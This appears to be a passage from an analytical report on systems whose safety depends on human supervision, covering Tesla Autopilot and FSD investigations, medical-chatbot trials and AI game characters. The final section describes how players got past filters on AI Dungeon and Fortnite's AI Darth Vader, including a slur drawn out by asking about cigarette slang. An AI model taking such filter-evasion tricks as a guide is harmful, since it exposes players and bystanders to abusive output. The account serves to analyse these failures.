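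These percentages describe only crashes, so they don't measure how often Autopilot drivers in general stop watching. Drivers who looked up in time mostly avoided crashing and don't appear in the sample. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mainly received data automatically from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. The investigation therefore didn't establish whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. NHTSA based its finding of a defect on drivers repeatedly hitting things they had plenty of time to see.

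NHTSA found that many of the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver. Those criteria relied on hands on the wheel, which a car can sense more easily than attention. A driver could pass the check by keeping a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. InsideEVs reports that some drivers of older Teslas bypassed even that check, but the crash findings would be a problem for Tesla even if nobody had.

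The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, had already criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" in 2020, after a fatal crash in 2018, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, while competitors used words such as "assist". It concluded that the gap between what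 drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

### The recall and its remedy

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes Tesla made. It enlarged the attention warnings on two models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and tightened the checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers repeatedly locked out for inattention would lose Autopilot for a week. With a new setting on, overriding the steering also switches off cruise control, so a driver who does it by accident notices the car slowing down.

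NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened another into whether the remedy, a software update, had worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update: nine frontal collisions, six on slippery roads and five after accidental overrides. None involved a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The count alone can't establish whether the crash rate had fallen, because the rate also depends on how far the cars had driven.

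NHTSA's testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the cabin camera could not see the driver. The setting for accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who had turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. A driver who doesn't realise that the cruise control can keep running after they steer is unlikely to look for this setting in a menu.

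Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure shows how many cars have the new software, but whether their drivers now watch the road has to be measured separately. If the remedy had been to replace a faulty brake part, the same figure would mean the problem was nearly solved.

### Benavides v. Tesla

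On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, on a type of two-lane road that the manual excluded from Autopilot use. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

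The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning and didn't brake. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed. He told the police that he had looked down while using cruise control.

In about three months of owning the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many less than ten minutes apart. He had another on his last drive and was one chime away from the next when he crashed. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Under the rule Tesla introduced with the recall, that many strikeouts would have been enough to suspend him several times.

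McGee testified that he understood it was his job to watch the road and react to stop signs, but he also said he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can know that he is responsible for avoiding a crash and still trust the car to avoid it. More warnings about responsibility would have repeated what McGee already knew without correcting his mistake about what the car could do.

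In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Reuters (2025) put the compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier and was not a defendant in the trial.

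Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding, pressing the accelerator and taking his eyes off the road. The company said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that none combined all the features the plaintiffs' experts thought Autopilot should have had: a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. It also warned that punishing companies for safety features that "may embolden a few reckless drivers" would discourage them from developing such features.

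The argument about causation is serious. The plaintiffs' own experts agreed that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone in any car. Drivers without Autopilot run that stop sign, too. Nobody can establish what McGee would have done with a different system, so the jury had to judge what was likely.

Tesla's argument about recklessness is weaker. McGee's behaviour may have been extreme, but Tesla had three months of data showing that he would probably do something like it again, which makes him a poor example of a driver no manufacturer can plan for. The people he hit had never agreed to rely on his supervision. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, an earlier jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which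 the driver had been drinking. But that claim came from the driver's side, whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce backed Tesla, warning about the effect on innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

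### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can follow a route, change lanes and handle junctions, but it still needs a driver to supervise it. During the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA counted 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD but did not include them in the total of 467. It has since opened separate investigations into FSD.

One NHTSA investigation concerns Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD relies on cameras, and glare, fog and dust can obscure their view. The car should detect this and alert the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did so only immediately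 before impact or not at all. Tesla updated the detection software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

A driverless taxi has to detect fog and stop by itself. When FSD fails to detect fog, the only safeguard left is a driver who happens to be watching, so safety then depends on the driver's behaviour. The driver may have little reason to suspect a problem if the car carries on as usual.

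NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that FSD had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. The agency was examining 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua article in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A driver supervising FSD as it approaches a red light has to decide within a second or two whether the car is about to brake, and a driver who has seen it stop at a hundred red lights will probably wait too long.

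A driver who can correct the system's mistakes can also introduce mistakes, so a safety claim for a supervised system has to allow for both. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026). NHTSA is also investigating.

NHTSA's position is therefore stricter than Tesla's defence in court. The agency accepts that the driver is responsible for supervising a Level 2 car, but it expects the manufacturer to design for how drivers actually supervise it. However, upgrading an investigation does not mean NHTSA has found FSD defective, and nine crashes among more than three million cars give little indication of how often the system fails.

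### Scientists who check AI output

Worden's research network is safe if a competent scientist checks its output, so it depends on a supervisor just as Autopilot does. Scientists can stop, look something up and return to it the next day, so slow recovery of attention matters much less for them than for drivers. But most of a good model's output is correct, so a scientist who skips the checking usually gets the same result sooner.

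References are a useful test because they are easy to check. Language models sometimes invent papers, and searching for the title normally reveals this in under a minute. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It confirmed 100 invented references in 51 papers, or about one paper in 95. The researchers who wrote those papers are experts in the technology that probably produced the references, and their papers had also passed peer review.

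GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a paper exists. The meaning of the rate is a more important uncertainty, because it covers all accepted papers, including those whose authors wrote every reference themselves. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the authors had used a model for their references, the rate among them would be about 5 per cent. The scan also missed any invented references that authors caught before submission, so it can't show what share of a model's mistakes authors fail to catch.

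The conference's organisers rightly pointed out that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. But the result is still a reason not to rely on expert checking by default. Authors who didn't look up a title may not have checked their proofs or analysis code for subtle errors either, and those errors take far longer to find. Peer reviewers are a weak second check, since few look up every reference and many assume the authors have.

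A program can search for every reference before submission and flag those that don't exist, without relying on anyone to stay alert. Judging whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it is much harder to automate, so the scientist still has to read the paper.

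## Medical chatbots and the patients who consult them

A patient who asks a chatbot about a bad headache often wants to know whether to see a doctor, and usually can't check the answer without seeing one. In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, 32 per cent of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which cites the poll, also describes a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five involved personal symptoms or a discussion of a condition, and questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed.

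Whether a medical chatbot is safe depends on its users, who have to report the symptoms that matter, pick out the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions, and then act on it. Developers can measure a model's medical knowledge without involving patients, and the best models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. But those scores don't show whether a person with a headache who consults the chatbot will get the right care.

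### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how people use medical chatbots comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five next steps: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers combined these lists into the answer key for conditions.

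The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each responded to up to two medical scenarios as if they were at home. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. All participants had to choose a next step and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

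When the researchers gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so.

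The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3 per cent of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, a rate not significantly different from the control group's. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The fall from 94.9 to 34.5 per cent probably overstates how much the conversations reduced accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model answering alone could list any number. The question of what the patient should do next allows a fairer comparison, because both people and models had to choose one of five options. On that question, the models scored 56.3 per cent alone and the people using them scored about 44 per cent. Even if patients had told them everything, the models would have sent more than four in ten to the wrong place.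 Llama 3 scored 48.8 per cent alone, which was not significantly better than the people using it.

The comparison between chatbot users and the control group doesn't have this problem, since people in both groups wrote their own lists. It is also the most relevant comparison for someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine, and the chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure.

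Users don't seem to have noticed the problem the trial found. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. A company that relied on customer satisfaction would therefore have had no warning of the problem.

### Where the information was lost

Information can be lost when the patient leaves out a symptom or doesn't take up a correct suggestion from the chatbot. Bean and colleagues found that GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0 per cent and Command R+ in 73.2 per cent. The average, about 69 per cent, is well below the 94.9 per cent the models achieved when they were given the whole scenario, but about twice the rate at which users named a relevant condition in their final answers.

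The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. One person given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

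CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half the mistakes appeared to result from user error. But a patient who doesn't mention where the pain is may not know it matters. Doctors ask about such details because they expect patients to leave some out, and a chatbot can ask too.

GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people with the brain-bleed scenario. It told one that it was an emergency and the other to lie down in a dark room. In Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, the difference seems to come down to wording, since one user described the "worst headache ever" and the other a "terrible" one. But in the transcripts, only the user who got the correct advice mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of a brain bleed, so a doctor might also have responded differently to the two messages. However,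 both users reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can indicate meningitis, a condition on the doctors' list for this scenario. The advice to lie down was therefore dangerous even though that user hadn't mentioned the sudden onset.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with what users left out. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended that a participant in Britain call a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

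Users still had to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions users gave in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so users did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back information to see whether the chatbot would get the answer without it. That is a reasonable way to test competence, but it makes a wrong answer more likely.

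A rough calculation shows which loss matters more. The share of users who named a relevant condition is approximately

P(user names it) = P(chatbot mentions it) × P(user adopts it, once mentioned)

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 69 per cent of conversations, but at most 34.5 per cent of users named one, so users adopted a relevant suggestion no more than about half the time. If every user had described the symptoms fully and the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of conversations, but users had still adopted only half of those suggestions, about 47 per cent would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as in the control group. If the conversations had stayed as they were but users had adopted every relevant suggestion, the figure would have been 69 per cent.

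This calculation assumes a fixed adoption rate, but the rate might rise if a chatbot with all the facts offered a shorter and more convincing list. Still, the calculation suggests that it would not be enough for patients to describe their symptoms fully, because many would read the right answer and then choose something else.

Users with medical training may choose better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who had a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. The cases differed from those in the Oxford study, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the trial shows that a person with a model can do much better than a person alone. Unlike most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms, medical students know which findings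 to report and can tell when a suggestion doesn't fit them.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer would normally test a medical chatbot with exam questions or simulated patients, because both are much cheaper than a trial with people. Bean and colleagues checked whether either test would have predicted their results.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60 per cent, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. But a model's score on a condition was largely uncorrelated with how well its users handled the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right.

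Noise may explain some of the lack of correlation. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, so a single answer changed that score by 17 percentage points. But noise doesn't explain why the models' exam scores were so much higher than their users' results. Whoever writes an exam question has already selected the relevant facts and put them into medical language, which is the part of the task that patients found difficult.

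Simulated patients have to hold a conversation, which should bring their results closer to those of real people, but they still did much better. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. They ran every combination of scenario and model ten times, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients chose the right next step in 57.3 per cent of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent.

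If the simulated patients had struggled with the same scenarios as real people, a developer could still have used them to find the dangerous cases, even if the overall score was too high. To test whether they did, the researchers plotted real users' accuracy on each scenario against simulated users' accuracy and fitted a straight line for each model. The slope of the line is the average change in real users' accuracy when simulated users' accuracy rises by one percentage point.

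| Model | Slope for the right next step | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

If the slope were 1, real people would do 10 points better on a scenario where simulated patients did 10 points better. GPT-4o's slope was 0.33, so real people did only about 3 points better. A slope of zero would mean that the simulated result doesn't help predict the real one.

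For relevant conditions, all three slopes are close to zero or slightly negative. Each line is based on only ten scenarios and the margins of error are wide, so Bean and colleagues' conclusion that there was "no relationship at all" is a little too strong. The range for Command R+ runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the simulation might have had modest value. But the highest value in any of the six ranges is 0.62, far below the slope of 1 that would mean a one-for-one match.

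The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right next step either in all ten runs or in none. This exaggerates the differences between scenarios and so flattens the slopes for the next step, which may therefore understate how well the simulation ranked the scenarios. The lack of variation is a more serious problem for estimating risk, because a developer needs to know what share of people go wrong to estimate how often the behavioural condition fails. Ten successes out of ten look like evidence that a scenario is safe, even though a large minority of real people might get it wrong.

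The uniformity probably arose because all ten simulated patients were the same model with the same instructions. They had the complete scenario and instructions to put it into everyday language, so nothing in particular would make them leave out where the pain was, ask only about stress or withhold something as a test. Better simulated patients might do these things, but their designer would first need to know how often real patients do them.

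### How far the Oxford result reaches

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and companies have replaced its models several times since. According to CNA, an OpenAI spokesperson said that current models are significantly better at health questions than the company's model in the trial, which it has phased out. The spokesperson cited internal data showing fewer invented facts and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. The claim is probably true, and newer models should score higher than the 56.3 per cent the trial's models achieved on their own. But the data, as described, concern the models' mistakes, whereas most of the trial's participants failed to name a relevant condition even though the models usually could.

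A better model also can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gives results for a version of Qwen3, a more recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three sets of multiple-choice medical cases. The model answered 86 to 91 per cent of cases correctly when it had full information about the patient, but 58 to 69 per cent when it had limited information and couldn't ask for more.

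The participants read about a fictional patient rather than seeking help for an illness of their own, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, told CNA that people may consult a chatbot differently about their own health. The direction of this bias is unclear. Someone with a real pain in the side knows where it is without looking it up and has a strong reason to keep asking questions. But participants had every relevant fact in writing, while a real patient has to notice, remember and describe the symptoms, possibly while frightened. These problems affect the absolute percentages more than the comparison with the control group, which read the same scenarios for the same pay.

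Using common conditions may have favoured the control group, because many people already know something about gallstones or hay fever. A chatbot could help more with rare diseases, where a search engine is less useful to somebody who doesn't know what to type.

### Newer products and trials

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, in January 2026. Researchers soon tested it on 60 cases written by medical professionals across 21 fields (Dennstädt, *ChatGPT Health*). Ramaswamy and colleagues published the results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department.

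In some versions of the cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues also added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds that the recommendation would change by 11.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. Patients often repeat what their families think, for example by typing "my husband says it's just indigestion". A patient who reports every symptom accurately can therefore still get worse advice by including someone else's opinion.

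No members of the public took part in that test, so it can't measure the gap that the Oxford trial found. But it shows that a 2026 product could still get urgency wrong when given a complete, professionally written case.

The most encouraging results come from chatbots that interview the patient. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) describe a trial that Google ran through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026, with 13,917 people who wanted to discuss their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a chatbot. One responded to whatever the user brought up, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before listing possible diagnoses. Some asked the standard questions doctors learn, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse, while others chose their own.

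The four versions of the chatbot that interviewed the user were about 28 per cent more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Whether the chatbot asked the standard questions or its own made no significant difference. This is good evidence that a developer can recover much of the information patients leave out without teaching them anything. Interviewing also makes safety depend less on patients' behaviour, because they still have to answer questions but no longer have to know what is relevant.

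Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbot with doctors. Both listed up to five diagnoses from the same transcript, and the chatbot's odds of including the patient's actual diagnosis were 2.56 times as high as the doctors'. This resembles Worden's example of a network that diagnoses better than human doctors "in the same circumstances". But the doctors had only a conversation that the chatbot had conducted, whereas they can normally ask their own questions and look at the patient.

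Another weakness of the trial is that the researchers judged accuracy only for the 1,228 of 13,917 people who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and relied on them to report it correctly. More importantly, they scored the chatbot's list but not what patients believed or did after reading it. In Oxford, too, the chatbots usually mentioned a relevant condition, but at least half of the people who saw one didn't adopt it.

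Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford trial's drop in accuracy largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from non-experts. That explanation only partly fits the Oxford figures. Accuracy fell from 95 to 69 per cent before or during the chatbot's reply, but the larger drop, from 69 to under 35 per cent, came afterwards, when the user had to choose. An interview helps before the reply. It might also help the user choose if it produces a shorter list, but a list of five diagnoses is longer than the average of 2.21 conditions in the Oxford trial.

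Google has also tested a chatbot on a less demanding task, preparing people for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that had only minimal instructions with two versions that followed a set procedure. Among people who answered a survey, 73.8 per cent of those who used the structured versions felt prepared for their visit, against 57.0 per cent of those who used the minimal one. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the conversations rated 67.2 per cent of those with the structured versions as comprehensive, against 50.6 per cent of those with the minimal one, and rated all versions highly for safety.

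These are real improvements over another chatbot, but the trial doesn't show that people were better prepared than they would have been with a search engine or a sheet of paper. The doctors' ratings and the patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a patient's feeling of being prepared can't replace a check of what the chatbot produced. People completed the whole procedure in only 57.7 per cent of the conversations that the researchers analysed, and the doctors reviewed only completed ones.

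The main safeguard in this use is that the patient is about to see a doctor, who may catch something the chatbot misses. A person using a chatbot to decide whether to make an appointment doesn't have that protection.

AMIE, a Google system that takes medical histories, had even closer supervision when it was used with real patients. Physicians watched its conversations with 98 people at one hospital and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). They did correct or add to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3 per cent, and the study had no comparison group. Its findings apply to a chatbot used while a physician watches, and almost nobody at home can arrange that.

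The gap has probably narrowed in getting information from patients, at least with chatbots that ask for it, but there is little evidence on whether patients make better decisions afterwards. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, notes that studies of symptom checking and of trust in AI advice mostly measure what people say they intend to do, and seldom whether they followed the advice or sought care.

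Two larger trials could add evidence. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes an ongoing nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, which Google is running with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. The trial most similar to Oxford's took place in China between April and July 2025. According to a registry record that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, it aimed to recruit 6,360 adults, who used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine to work through one of 48 medical scenarios. Participants gave a diagnosis and a level of urgency before and after using the tool, so the researchers can see whether it changed wrong answers to right ones or the reverse. The record, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

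However, the Chinese trial's exclusion rules could make the chatbot look better than it is. The researchers recruited only people with a good record in online surveys, and excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three minutes with a search engine. These rules removed participants who weren't trying, but also anyone who asked DeepSeek one hurried question and accepted the answer, as some patients do.

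## Computer games with AI characters and what players do with them

A strange answer from a game character usually does the player no harm, and the player may even have been trying to get one, whereas a wrong answer from a medical chatbot can lead a sick person to stay home instead of getting care. Worden's condition for a safe game is that players never do anything addictive or harmful. Some players in any large game will break that condition, so the amount of harm that follows matters, as does whether the game is safe when players behave well.

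### Written and generated lines

When writers script a character, the developer has a finite list of lines. Someone can read every line before release, and if one turns out to be offensive, the company knows which to delete. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Native Games* that even older games that adapt to the player while running choose from a range their designers set. A language model composes a new line in reply to whatever the player types or says, and nobody at the company has read it beforehand. Nick Walton, who co-founded the games company Latitude, told Utah Business that with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to work out how to add constraints.

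A developer can test a sample of conversations, but players will look for the ones the developer missed. Suppose a filter stops all but one in 10,000 attempts to make a character say something vile. If a million players each try once, about 100 will succeed. Any of them can post the wording online, and anyone who copies it will have a much better chance of success than one in 10,000.

Looking for such gaps is also a normal way to play. In the drawing game iNNk, players try to draw a word so that a teammate can guess it but a neural network can't. *Dealing with Adversarial Player Strategies in the Neural Network Game iNNk* (2021) describes an attempt to counter the tricks players developed against the network.

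### AI Dungeon

Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched the text adventure AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. More than a million people played in the first six weeks. The game first used a model that OpenAI had released openly, and Latitude added the more powerful GPT-3 in July 2020. Xu and colleagues don't count AI Dungeon as a game in the strict sense, because it has no stable goals and no way to win or lose.

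In April 2021 OpenAI's new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed players publishing such stories and was the one to approach OpenAI. Either way, Latitude had to introduce a filter quickly or risk losing access to the model.

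It is unclear how common these stories were. Wired reports that a player who had exploited a security flaw analysed 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit words in 31 per cent of them. But that figure includes stories about consenting adults, which Latitude allowed, so it doesn't measure how often players broke the rule.

Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April without telling players. The filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop". One player told Vice that their character, a mother, couldn't hug her children goodbye before work (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*). The filter also missed some stories it should have caught.

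Many players accepted the ban but objected to Latitude's staff reading their private fiction. If a flag looked correct, staff could read that player's other stories too. One player was using the game to deal with having been sexually abused as a child, and a filter for sexual content involving minors could easily flag such stories. The complaints about privacy and about mistaken flags were hard to resolve together, because the obvious way to correct a filter's mistakes is to have a person read what it flagged.

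The worry about privacy proved justified in May 2021, when someone posted about 100 extracts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* attributes the leak to a contractor labelling data for OpenAI, and says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge.

The model also sometimes introduced sexual content by itself, and as a result Latitude banned some players for text they hadn't written. Community members found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used for extra training, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's underlying model contained some too. Worden's condition is not enough to make a game safe, because a player who does nothing harmful can still receive harmful content.

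Latitude also had early warning. Wired reports that players were posting in the game's first months about it writing children into sexual scenes, although Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* dates the problems to the later arrival of GPT-3. Walton told Utah Business in February 2021 that the amount of pornography was "not something we expected". That is understandable for a hackathon project in 2019, but it is a poor excuse for July 2020, when Latitude adopted a stronger model without the filters OpenAI required of most other customers. Staff could have played a thousand innocent stories and counted how many turned sexual. This would have shown how often the model introduced sexual content on its own, and nobody would have had to predict how players would abuse it.

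In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read private stories. It also began using its own models for requests that OpenAI's filter rejected, so that players could continue. Under a later system described by AI Dungeon, the model writes several replies, and the player receives one that passes the filter. Latitude no longer moderates unpublished stories.

Having the model write several replies makes false positives less annoying. If a filter wrongly rejects one harmless reply in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects three in a row once in 1,000 turns. In practice the mistakes would cluster. For example, every reply in a story set in a nursery school is likely to mention children. Extra replies also don't help with harmful text that the filter misses. But this approach restricts what the model can write, so safety depends less on the player.

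Some players had left by then. The game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks of the first filter. NovelAI, a rival using a model outside OpenAI's control, attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server in a few days. Most may just have wanted privacy, but one company's filter can't stop a determined player from switching to a rival.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

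Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, its online shooting game, on 16 May 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the replies, and a model trained on the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones spoke them, with his family's agreement. The character went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8.30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), people were sharing a clip in which a streamer swore at Vader and he repeated the word while scolding her for vulgarity. About 40 minutes later, another clip showed him using a homophobic slur.

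The player got Vader to say the slur by asking about British slang for cigarettes. Players also got him to say an innocent-looking name that sounds obscene aloud. A filter that only checks the text for forbidden words would miss that name. It could catch the swear word, but Vader was quoting the word to object to it, and an instruction to disapprove of bad language might even encourage that reply.

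Epic told a Kotaku reporter that it had pushed a fix "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game", as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. It announced the fix publicly at 11.19, more than four hours after launch and about two hours after the slur clip appeared. Epic could have changed the software before announcing it, so both times could be right. Either response is fast, but Epic described the fix as a correction to how Vader answered that prompt, which wouldn't necessarily stop other tricks.

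Epic had expected players to try. It said its employees and outside experts had "rigorously tested" the safeguards, according to Fast Feed's *'Fortnite' Players Are Already Making AI Darth Vader Swear*, a summary of a Wired report. In less than 90 minutes, players found something the testers had missed or hadn't fixed. But Epic had limited the damage. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that the character was off for children until a parent consented, and that Vader would leave a team if a player kept baiting him. Worden's condition failed on the first morning, but the main results were offensive clips and embarrassment for Epic and Disney.

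On the Monday after the launch, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair-labour-practice charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that employs Fortnite's performers. The union supported the right of actors' estates to control digital copies of their voices, but objected that Llama had replaced human performers, including people who used to imitate Vader in games, without telling the union or bargaining over terms. Newsday quotes the allegation that the company "failed and refused to bargain in good faith". If the allegation is right, the launch would have harmed those performers regardless of how players treated Vader.

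Epic has since given similar tools to the outside developers who build their own games, called islands, inside Fortnite. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) says professional actors agreed to have their performances used for the voices of 36 characters. Their agreement addresses consent, but not necessarily the union's demand to bargain.

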